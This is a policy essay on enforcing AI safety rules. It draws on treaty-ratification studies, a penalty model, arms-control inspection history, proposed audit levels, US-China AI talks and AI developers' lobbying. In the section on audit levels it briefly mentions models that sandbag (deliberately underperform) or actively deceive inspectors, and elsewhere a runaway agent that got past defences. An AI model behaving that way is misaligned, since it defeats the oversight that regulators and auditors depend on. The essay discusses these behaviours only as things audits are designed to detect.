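Existing laws and proposals come close to this idea without adopting it. Illinois exempts good-faith mistakes from its ban on misleading statements about risk, but Wilson Sonsini mentions no reduced penalty for a company that reports its own violation. The safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues recommend would protect researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, but not developers that report their own faults.

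### Expiry dates, appeals and recognised standards

An expiry date could make a strict law easier to accept, because nobody knows what inspecting AI systems will involve in five years. Most members of the Bangladesh Accord signed a new agreement when the first one expired. But expiry can leave a gap between agreements. When the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty expired in 2009, the United States lost its on-site inspections of Russian nuclear forces for more than a year. An AI law could avoid this by keeping the old rules in force until legislators replace them. Brundage and colleagues instead propose that audit findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

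A chance to challenge findings before publication would protect developers from an auditor's mistakes. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. In Illinois, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the audit report, which leaves some time to object, though Wilson Sonsini describes no formal appeal. An appeal does the public little harm if it covers only facts and has a short deadline. Without a deadline, a developer could delay unfavorable findings until after a release.

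Recognised standards address ambiguity most directly, because they let a developer learn in advance what an auditor will look for. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to supervise them under government-approved standards. Illinois already lets a developer choose to follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's own rules. A developer that does so complies with state law only to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet it is a violation. Companies may lobby for a weak federal standard and then choose it, but Illinois limits this risk by accepting only a standard that matches its own requirements for risk assessment and independent audits.

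## Do heavier penalties keep participants away?

Small fines may not deter cheating, but large ones may keep out parties that would have followed the rules. Downs and colleagues argued that governments keep penalties light enough to bear because they expect that they will someday want to cheat. Koremenos expected penalties to attract members to some treaties, because each member wants the others bound. Both could be right about different treaties, so we need to know how much penalties usually reduce membership and what makes the effect larger.

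### Ratification of 211 environmental treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties by 2006 (*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*). All the treaties were open to every country, but ratifications ranged from 1 to 180 per treaty.

The researchers read each treaty, recorded whether it contained features such as numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement, and estimated how each feature related to the number of ratifications. They allowed for the treaty's subject, how long it had been open, and whether it protected something all countries share, such as the atmosphere. They expected targets, monitoring and enforcement all to reduce ratifications, but only targets did.

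| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Help for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Help for developing countries | +648% | Yes |

The enforcement estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 percent range from about 22 percent fewer ratifications to 44 percent more. So the study found no sign that enforcement clauses deter countries from ratifying, but it can't rule out a drop of about a fifth.

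The huge figure for developing countries probably overstates how much help increases participation, because negotiators are most likely to offer help in treaties that need both rich and poor countries to join. Those treaties might have attracted many members anyway.

An earlier working paper with the same title, also by Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, covers 212 treaties and differs on two points. Numerical targets reduced ratifications by only 13 percent, which could easily be due to chance. It also separated three kinds of dispute settlement. Compared with treaties that had no procedure, those that sent disputes to an outside body, such as the International Court of Justice, had 121 percent more ratifications, and those under which members only had to find an agreed solution had 74 percent more. Treaties with elaborate procedures of their own had no significant advantage, which fits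 Guzman's argument that a tribunal can make a deal worth less.

It is unclear why the estimate for targets changed between the two versions, but neither version found a significant effect of enforcement. The working paper also reports separate results for rich, poor, large, small, democratic and autocratic countries, and enforcement made no significant difference in any of these groups.

### Weak clauses and missing treaties

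A country has little reason to stay out of a treaty over a penalty it expects nobody to impose. Bernauer and colleagues accept that this may explain their result, since most enforcement clauses in environmental treaties are probably only nominal. They counted the Kyoto Protocol as having enforcement because it relied on a committee to oversee how members carried it out. They also counted the Montreal Protocol, though its members never fined Russia for missing its deadline. These clauses have little in common with a fine of 3 percent of a company's revenue.

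Negotiators may also have removed harsh penalties before countries had a chance to reject them. Only 30 percent of the treaties in the working paper had any enforcement clause, while 75 percent had numerical targets. Bernauer and colleagues reply that if negotiators tailored treaties to suit everyone, membership would not vary so much from one treaty to another. That variation shows that negotiators often misjudge what countries will ratify, but it doesn't show that they leave in penalties they expect countries to refuse. The researchers concede that their method probably understates how much targets deter countries, and may also understate the deterrent effect of monitoring and enforcement.

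Two members of the same team, Spilker and Koubi (2016), later reached a less hopeful result in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*. They tracked about 160 countries' yearly decisions on whether to ratify 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring or enforcement, and dispute settlement. The odds that a country would ratify a hard treaty in a given year were almost 24 percent lower than for a soft one.

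But a treaty could count as hard without any enforcement. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for instance, qualified through its targets and dispute procedures. The result held when Spilker and Koubi required hard treaties to have all three features, but those treaties all had targets as well as enforcement, so the targets alone may have deterred countries.

*The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of this research by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, concludes that stricter treaties attract fewer members but that monitoring and enforcement rules don't necessarily reduce membership. The survey also describes a study of 55 agreements in which precise targets were associated with more ratifications, so the finding on strictness is contested. In some of the theoretical models it cites, penalties increase membership under certain conditions.

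The treaty evidence therefore counts against the idea that any enforcement drives members away. It can't show how countries would respond to severe penalties, because few of these treaties had them.

### How large a fine can be

In August 2026 a writer with no formal training in game theory or computer science posted a simple model online to examine the same question for AI developers. Its values are illustrative, not estimated from data. A developer can join an agreement and follow its rules, join and secretly cheat, or stay outside.

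| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V | Benefit of membership | 0.48 |
| C | Cost of following the rules | 0.20 |
| G | Extra gain from cheating | 0.35 |
| H | Cost of hiding the cheating | 0.10 |
| p_cheat | Chance that a cheat is penalized | 0.50 |
| p_honest | Chance that an honest member is penalized by mistake | 0.06 |
| F | Size of the penalty | To be chosen |

An honest member gets V − C − p_honest × F, where V is the benefit of membership, C is the cost of following the rules, p_honest is the chance of being penalised by mistake, and F is the penalty. A member that cheats gets V + G − H − p_cheat × F, because it avoids C and makes an extra gain G, but pays H to hide the breach and has a chance p_cheat of being caught. A developer that stays outside gets zero. The amounts could be in billions of euros.

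Following the rules beats cheating only if the penalty is large enough:

F > (G + C − H) / (p_cheat − p_honest)

Joining beats staying outside only if the penalty is small enough:

F < (V − C) / p_honest

With the values in the table, the lower limit on the penalty is 0.45 / 0.44, or about 1.02, and the upper limit is 0.28 / 0.06, or about 4.67. Honest membership is the best choice at any penalty between these limits.

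In this example, a heavier penalty barely discourages honest developers. Raising it from 1.46 to 2.19 increases the average penalty for an honest developer by only 0.04, because inspectors seldom penalize one by mistake, but increases it by 0.37 for a developer that cheats. This offers another explanation for the treaty results. Countries that intend to comply may not mind enforcement if they trust it to be accurate.

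The benefit of membership depends on who else has joined. In the model, it equals 0.80 times the share of frontier AI capacity that the agreement covers and can verify, so 60 percent coverage gives 0.48. At 30 percent coverage, the benefit falls to 0.24 and the upper limit to 0.67, which is below the 1.02 needed to deter cheating. A developer might therefore refuse to join early under a penalty that it would accept later. Treaty negotiators often address this problem with a rule that the treaty takes effect only after enough countries have ratified it. Bellelli and colleagues describe a study of 55 agreements in which treaties with such a rule tended to attract more ratifications.

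### False sanctions

A false sanction is a penalty imposed by mistake on a party that followed the rules. False sanctions narrow the range of workable penalties. They lower the heaviest penalty developers would accept, because joining becomes riskier for honest developers. They also raise the lightest penalty that would deter violations, because following the rules gives less protection from punishment.

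If inspectors penalize 20 percent of honest members instead of 6 percent, a penalty must exceed 1.50 to deter cheating but stay below 1.40 to keep honest developers in, so no penalty does both. With the other values unchanged, this happens once the error rate passes about 19 percent.

One remedy is to make developers worse off if they stay outside, for example through lost customers. If outsiders lose 0.30, an honest developer will tolerate more risk inside, and the upper limit rises to 0.58 / 0.20, or 2.90. The lower limit stays at 1.50, so a workable range exists again. Honest members are still sometimes penalized by mistake, but they remain because leaving would be worse for them.

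| Situation | Minimum to deter cheating | Maximum to keep honest members | Does any penalty work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original values | 1.02 | 4.67 | Yes |
| 20% of honest members penalized | 1.50 | 1.40 | No |
| The same, but outsiders lose 0.30 | 1.50 | 2.90 | Yes |
| 70% of cheats and 30% of honest members penalized | 1.13 | 0.93 | No |

The model assumes that detection can improve while the rate of mistakes stays the same. That is possible if inspectors get better evidence, such as complete computer logs. But if they simply start to treat doubtful evidence as proof of a breach, they will catch more cheats and also punish more honest developers. The last row shows this second case, which the model leaves out. In this example, no penalty is workable.

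Mistakes seem especially likely in the early years of AI inspection, because some audit methods don't exist yet and lawyers disagree about what the rules cover. A fair hearing can reduce them. Bernauer and colleagues argue that dispute settlement procedures help separate real violations from mistaken suspicions, which may partly explain why treaties with such procedures attract more members. If so, a developer might accept a larger maximum fine in return for a better appeal. Lawmakers who choose only between strict and lenient laws would miss this trade.

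The model is also limited to one developer making one decision, so it leaves out rivals' reactions and the chance to build a reputation over time. It assumes that every increase in coverage adds the same benefit, although the agreement might be nearly worthless until one particular rival joins. It also compares only average results. A company that a single penalty could bankrupt would be more cautious than the averages suggest, so its upper limit would be lower.

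The model's largest weakness is that it lets developers freely choose to stay outside, whereas under a national law, staying outside would mean giving up the market. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in Europe and faces a 6 percent chance each year of a mistaken fine of $1.5 billion. The risk costs it an average of $90 million a year, less than 1 percent of its European revenue. It would probably stay, depending on its profit margin. Heavier penalties are more likely to make it lobby against the law or challenge fines in court than to drive it out.

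### Fines in Illinois and Europe

The Illinois attorney general can seek as much as $1 million the first time a developer breaks the law and as much as $3 million each time after that, depending on severity, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York has the same limits. Only the attorney general can sue under the Illinois law.

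The European Commission's maximum fine under the AI Act is much larger, at 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million for companies with revenue below €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, or for refusing to hand over documents or give access to a model for evaluation. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These steps should make false sanctions less likely, though legal fees can still be high.

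Here are the maximum fines for a developer just above the Illinois law's $500 million revenue threshold and for a very large developer, assumed to have revenue of $50 billion.

| Maximum fine | Share of $500 million | Share of $50 billion | Time a $50 billion company takes to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois, first violation | 0.2% | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
| Illinois, later violation | 0.6% | 0.006% | About half an hour |
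| EU | About 3% | 3% | About 11 days |

In the model, if a cheat has a 50 percent chance of being punished and an honest developer has a 6 percent chance, a $3 million fine deters only breaches worth less than $1.3 million to the company, while a $1.5 billion fine deters breaches worth up to $660 million. A very large developer could gain far more than $1.3 million by releasing a model a week early, so the Illinois fine alone would give it little reason to wait. A court might count one episode as several violations, and bad publicity would add to the loss, but the fine itself would still be small.

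The Illinois attorney general, Kwame Raoul, seemed to recognise this when the governor signed the law. "One could argue that $3 million is not enough", he said, but he called it a first step, as Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* records. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. Fines of this size didn't put them off, but almost any company of their size could afford them, so their support doesn't show whether they would support a law with fines like Europe's.

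The European fines are a better test of whether developers tolerate large penalties. But the Commission has yet to impose one, and until it does, companies may be judging the maximum fine by how likely they think it is to be used, as countries may have done with enforcement clauses in environmental treaties.

### Exclusion from a market

A company can pay a fine and go on as before, but exclusion from a market lasts until the company complies, so its losses keep growing, as they did for tanker owners whose ships were stuck in port. The size of the penalty also adjusts automatically, because the companies that earn the most from a market lose the most when they are shut out. Exclusion also keeps the product away from customers during the dispute, which a fine doesn't do.

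Excluding companies from a market can encourage or discourage participation, depending on what triggers the exclusion. If a government excludes only companies that refuse inspection, staying out becomes less attractive, so penalties can be higher before companies prefer to refuse. The American law on Chinese auditors worked this way. If the government also excludes companies whenever inspectors find a breach, those that accept inspection face a very large added penalty, and an honest developer has to worry that one mistaken finding could shut it out of the whole market. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by making exclusion automatic for companies that refuse inspection but requiring a court's approval to exclude a company over a disputed finding.

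Illinois already uses a mild version of the first kind. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version printed before the governor signed it, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This is unlikely to keep anyone away, because filing a form is easy, but it shows that legislators can make taking part a condition of market access without also requiring a perfect record.

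Governments are often reluctant to exclude a company because doing so also hurts its customers, such as a hospital or ministry that would lose an AI model it relies on. That reluctance weakens the threat. In the model's terms, a penalty of 10 imposed on one cheat in 20 averages 0.50 per cheat, less than the 0.73 average from a fine of 1.46 imposed on half of all cheats.

### Evidence that would settle the question

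For treaties, researchers would need to record how severe each penalty was and whether members ever used it, not just whether the text had an enforcement clause. They would also need the drafts, to see whether negotiators had removed severe penalties. If they rarely had, and countries ratified treaties with severe penalties as readily as similar treaties with mild ones, the fear that penalties drive members away would look exaggerated. Treaties whose members later raised the penalties would be especially useful, because researchers could see which countries left.

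For AI developers, the best evidence would be a bill whose maximum fine changed during its passage while the rest of the text stayed the same. If companies supported it at $3 million and opposed it at 3 percent of revenue, the size of the penalty would be the likely reason. Comparing Illinois with the EU can't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the two laws differ in many other ways. The first large European fine would also provide evidence. If the fined company then withheld new models from Europe, the penalty would literally have kept a participant away. If the company challenged the fine in court but kept admitting inspectors, that would show resistance to the fine but not to inspection. Once courts had decided several such cases, the share of fines they cancelled would give a rough first estimate of how often honest developers are punished by mistake.

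## Can inspectors be let in without giving away secrets?

A company that fears losing a market will weigh that loss against the secrets inspectors might take. An AI developer's most valuable property is mostly information. A thief who copies a trained model avoids the cost of training it, and a rival's solution to a training problem may be only a few sentences for an engineer to remember. Governments have had similar worries about weapons inspectors for about a century, and they have sometimes found ways to address them.

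### How much openness an agreement needs

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals spend so much on weapons when they could both save money by agreeing to hold back. They argue that fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state can remove that fear by allowing inspections. But an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

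An agreement therefore has to let inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement.

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose secretly building a weapon costs a state 2 and has a 20 percent chance of success. A finished weapon is worth 40, so the average gain from cheating is 0.2 × 40 − 2 = 6. The state loses the benefits of the agreement, worth 10, if it finishes the weapon, because everyone then sees it, or if inspectors detect the unfinished work. If they detect it with probability *t*, the average loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*). The state no longer gains on average from cheating once *t* reaches 0.5.

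Now suppose the agreement is worth 12 to the inspecting side, while using what its inspectors learn to attack or build more weapons is worth 5 + 10*t*. The inspecting side will keep the agreement as long as *t* is no higher than 0.7, so any level of openness between 0.5 and 0.7 works. If inspections reveal twice as much, exploiting that knowledge is worth 5 + 20*t* and the upper limit falls to 0.35. Then no level of openness satisfies both sides, although both would gain from an agreement.

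In this model, the two sides could always agree if inspections gave away nothing useful, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could let inspectors go everywhere. They can also agree without inspectors if satellites and spies detect enough.

### Warships, palaces and missile factories

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because battleships took years to build and were easy for spies to see. Some navies exceeded the limits, as Downs and colleagues pointed out, but the British Admiralty thought small excesses mattered little and large ones would soon be noticed.

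The same governments failed to limit armies and aircraft. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance. Britain resisted inspection because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If inspectors had revealed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

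After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office also handled his personal security, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of these sites, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. An AI developer that refuses inspection may likewise be protecting something other than evidence of a violation.

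The best evidence that inspection design can help protect secrets comes from the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites couldn't reliably track these missiles because they were on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet government refused, and American officials later concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American radar, stealth technology and manufacturing.

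The negotiators then settled for more limited inspections. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*). The Americans also devised a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles from the same factory. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they thought they would see enough.

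### Whether secrecy is the real obstacle

The INF case is not clear-cut. Soviet leaders dropped their objections partly because they decided that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence rather than military strength. The factories still held the same secrets, and a sceptic could say that the leaders judged the risk to be small because they had come to want a treaty.

The main objection to Coe and Vaynman's theory is that rivals must be open to a deal in principle before the design of inspections matters, as Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that governments negotiate to gain an advantage as well as to prevent war, so they may reject a treaty that fully protects their secrets but locks in a rival's lead. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, is about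 how political upheaval at home can make arms control possible.

Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are hard to satisfy because the inspections that would reassure them expose too much. They also argue that even a government that wants military superiority should prefer to spend less to get it. Their cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, and the British and American records show officials worrying that adequate inspections would expose too much. This is good evidence that secrecy can block an agreement, but protecting secrets doesn't give either side a reason to want one.

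### Chemical plants and drug laboratories

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons allow a closer comparison, because the United States accepted inspectors in its chemical industry in 1997 but refused them in its drug industry in 2001.

American negotiators proposed very intrusive inspections for the chemical weapons treaty in 1984, but backed away as officials considered what foreign inspectors might see at American sites. Meanwhile, several countries held trial inspections at chemical plants, and Britain practised surprise inspections at military sites.

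The trials helped negotiators work out managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. A site may cover equipment, put away documents and switch off computers. It may restrict chemical tests to showing whether a banned substance is present, or let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of entering them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove that it complies in another way.

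The main American chemical trade association helped shape these rules and lobbied for the treaty. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

Congress then weakened the inspections through the 1998 law that put the treaty into effect. The law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. It also reduced the number of plants that had to report. If other countries copied the president's power to refuse inspections, any government with something to hide could use it.

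Under the treaty, a member can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of any site in another member state. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use such rights against a suspect with a powerful protector. The treaty's record therefore shows that companies will admit routine inspectors under managed access, but it provides much less evidence about whether a government would open a secret site to a hostile search.

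The 1972 treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added visits and investigations, also with managed access. The United States rejected the text in July 2001, arguing that it would catch few cheats and put defence research and company secrets at risk. The American drug industry had long warned that visiting inspectors could learn trade secrets.

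Secrecy is a plausible reason for the different outcomes. An inspector at a chemical plant can test for nerve gas and learn little about the company's other products. At a drug company, the microbe that makes the product may be the secret, and a few living cells may be enough to grow more. Inspections are also less conclusive in biology, because a small sample can quickly grow into a dangerous quantity. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspectors need to see more, and each look risks exposing more secrets. AI models resemble these microbes in that anyone who gets a copy can make more.

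But the two cases differ in other ways too:

- The chemical treaty restricts trade with countries outside it, and American companies said they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. Drug companies faced no such loss.
- Chemical companies had a decade of trials and talks behind them. Other governments held trial visits at biological sites and reported that secrets could stay safe, but American drug companies had much less experience of this.
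- A new president had taken office in 2001 who was more sceptical of arms control, although officials in the previous administration had doubts about the protocol as well.
- The American government had secrets of its own. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret biodefence projects that inspectors might have questioned.

The comparison therefore can't show that trade secrets determined the outcome. It does suggest that managed access alone is not enough, because the biological protocol also included it. The chemical companies had a tested way to protect their secrets and a financial reason to use it. Chinese officials likewise cited state secrets for years before opening audit files under the threat of a trading ban.

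### Who inspects under 33 treaties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed a database at Uppsala University of 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the countries inspected each other 95 percent of the time, and an international organisation supplied the inspectors 4.9 percent of the time. In treaties with more members, an international organisation supplied them 47.4 percent of the time.

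International inspectors also used cameras, seals and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other. All ten clauses that banned interference with satellites and similar surveillance were in treaties between two countries.

These are correlations from a two-day research event, and the database leaves out failed negotiations, so it can't show how often fear of spying prevented a treaty. But the pattern fits Coe and Vaynman's suggestion to use a third party that reports only whether a state has complied. They warn that this works only if both sides trust the third party to report cheating and to keep spies out.

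Companies should find that condition easier to meet than states do. A national court can punish an auditor who leaks, but no court has the same power over a rival government's spies. The auditor also doesn't sell a competing model, though its staff may later want to work for a company that does. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior AI engineers at $500,000 to $3 million, so a rival could easily hire an inspector away. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction.

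### What AI inspectors would need to see

Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, but that the same cluster of chips can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI inspectors therefore have to judge what a system can do and how its developer controls it, which usually takes more access than testing for a chemical like sarin.

| What inspectors examine | What they could learn | What it could expose |
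| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned | Whether the tested model is the one in use, and whether it has hidden abilities | The whole product, if someone copies them |
| Training records | Whether the company trained the models it declared, in the way it described | Methods and data that rivals could imitate |
| Internal deployments | Whether unreleased models have risky permissions | Future products and the size of the company's lead |
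| Records of chip use | Whether there was a large undeclared training run | Research priorities and spending |
| Staff | Whether people follow the written safety rules | Almost anything employees know |

Inspectors can test a model on the company's own machines without copying its weights, which may be the company's most valuable secret. Training methods are harder to protect, because an inspector who learns them can't forget them afterwards. Staff interviews are also hard to limit, but a company could allow questions about safety decisions and exclude questions about technical methods.

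Companies have reason to be cautious about letting inspectors in. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen research from at least two frontier developers, and an auditor who works with several developers would be an attractive target. But they warn that auditing only the public product may miss a riskier internal model.

### Four levels of access

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, an audit lasts from a few weeks to a few months. Auditors send questions to several versions of a model through the company's interface, with some safety filters switched off. They see limited private information about the system, but not the weights. Auditors have already run early pilots of this kind.

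The next level takes months and covers the company's practices as well as its models. Auditors get partial access to the insides of key systems, samples of training logs, some training data, records of chip use and past incidents, and interviews with staff in several departments. They rerun some of the company's tests and look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. They may also compare statistical signatures to check that the model they tested is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues expected this level to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their intellectual property and in standard methods.

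At the third level, inspectors work with the developer for several years, have full access to all its models, and may examine any area of concern. The highest level adds continuous checks designed to catch active deception, and Brundage and colleagues describe its results as "treaty-grade".

One proposal for protecting secrets is to show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also analyse or summarise documents too sensitive for the auditors to read. The full report would go to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, while the public would see a shorter or redacted version. Companies already share confidential information with financial auditors and potential buyers under similar terms.

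The AI summary is the least proven of these ideas, since auditors would have to trust that neither the company nor a fault in the system had distorted it. The other measures are ordinary commercial practice, so secrecy seems a weak reason to refuse audits at the two lower levels, though it is a stronger reason to resist the third, where an auditor can look anywhere to answer a question.

### Checking a rival government

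Two governments that distrust each other can't rely on a confidentiality agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined how countries could check each other's AI work when a well-resourced government is trying to cheat. They concluded that most methods still needed years of research, although physical access could often replace missing technology.

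| Method | What it would check | Readiness in late 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits to count chips and install cameras | Whether declared chips stay in place | Possible immediately, with access to data centres |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Many kinds of claim | Usable, with strong precedents |
| Limits on the data flowing between groups of chips | Whether chips could join a large training run | Minor changes to existing technology |
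| Chips that report their own location | Where the chips are | Needs new or added hardware and better security |
| Rerunning part of a declared job | Whether the chips did the work reported | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Secure areas inside chips that run only agreed code | Whether tests used the real model | Basic versions close, but perhaps not safe from a state |

The limit on data flow most resembles the sensor at Votkinsk. A model answering questions sends out a modest amount of text, but chips training a model together must exchange far more data. If inspectors restrict the connections between groups of chips, each group can still serve customers but can't efficiently take part in a large training run. The inspectors need physical access, but they never see the code. The method would not show whether a finished model was dangerous.

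A more ambitious proposal is to attach a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip to check what the chip does and enforce agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect rival governments to fear hidden weaknesses in each other's designs. They suggest passing everything through two processors, one made by each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Even then, both sides would have to trust the casing around the processors.

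Factory inspectors could also test a random sample of finished devices. If they test one in 1,000 and someone slips 1,000 altered devices into the supply, the chance of sampling at least one altered device is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With only 100 altered devices, the chance falls to about 10 percent. A small number might be enough to smuggle a model out, so sampling works better against a secret training run than against theft.

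These methods could show that a country is complying with a limit on training without revealing how it trains its models. But governments may also want to limit how AI is used. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the general difficulty of restricting a technology's military uses without losing its civilian benefits. If two governments each wanted to know whether the other's army was using AI to plan cyberattacks, inspectors would have to look at military systems, where the need for access conflicts most with the need for secrecy.

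### What the United States and China have agreed

By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Nothing they had announced gave either side a right to inspect the other.

Talks between the United States and China in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to American limits on chip exports. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security advisor, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

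Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. In September they added a channel for reporting AI incidents, but the announcement did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

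The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). In China's published account, which was more general, Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

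Even the US-China incident channel could expose secrets, because a government that reports a runaway agent may have to explain what the agent could do and which defences it got past. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. He added that each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents.

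The promise about military decisions would be very hard to check. An inspector would need to see inside command systems, and even then a human who approves every recommendation within a second might satisfy the wording. It would be easier for the two governments to start by counting chips in civilian data centres, but the objection about political will still applies. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on remote access to advanced chips. If the Chinese government expects to catch up, it has little reason to help verify a limit that keeps it behind.

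### A trial with planted violations

Brundage and colleagues recommend early pilots of the two highest audit levels. A useful pilot would measure what inspectors find and which secrets they reveal. The chemical industry's trials similarly tested whether plants could protect their secrets.

An independent organiser could plant violations at a willing developer, such as an undeclared training run, a missing incident report or an internal agent with more permissions than the records show. Inspectors would search for them with different levels of access, without knowing where they were. Some areas would contain no planted violations, so the organiser could also count false accusations.

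A second team would act as spies. They would read the inspectors' notes, question the inspectors about everything they remembered, and try to reproduce a training method or predict how an unreleased model performs. A third team would attempt the same tasks using only public information. The difference between the two teams' results would be an estimate of how much the inspection leaked.

The trial would need a fair number of violations. If inspectors found 8 out of 10, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent. If they found 32 out of 40, the range would narrow to about 64 to 91 percent. The trial would also need several developers, because one company's records may be unusually tidy.

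If inspectors found most of the violations at some level of access and the second team did no better than the third, developers could admit inspectors at that level without revealing much. If detection improved only when the second team also learned more, lawmakers would have to decide how much leakage to accept in exchange for better detection. The United States and China could run a similar trial in a data centre with older chips, each using its own experts as the spies.

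If a developer still refused to admit inspectors after its own engineers had watched the second team fail, it would probably have a reason other than protecting its secrets, such as fear of what the inspectors would find or of the penalties that might follow.

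## What AI developers did when inspection was about to become law

Since 2024, AI developers have had to take sides on a series of bills that would let outsiders inspect them or punish them for breaking safety rules. A developer's letter to a governor about such a bill is weaker evidence of acceptance than letting inspectors into its laboratory. But it is direct evidence about AI developers, while evidence from treaties and clothing factories applies to them only by analogy.

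### Two California bills

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and to keep the ability to shut the models down. If a violation caused serious harm, the state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

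OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules belonged in federal law. Elon Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes in July 2024, and legislators made many of them, such as dropping a planned state agency and limiting lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September.

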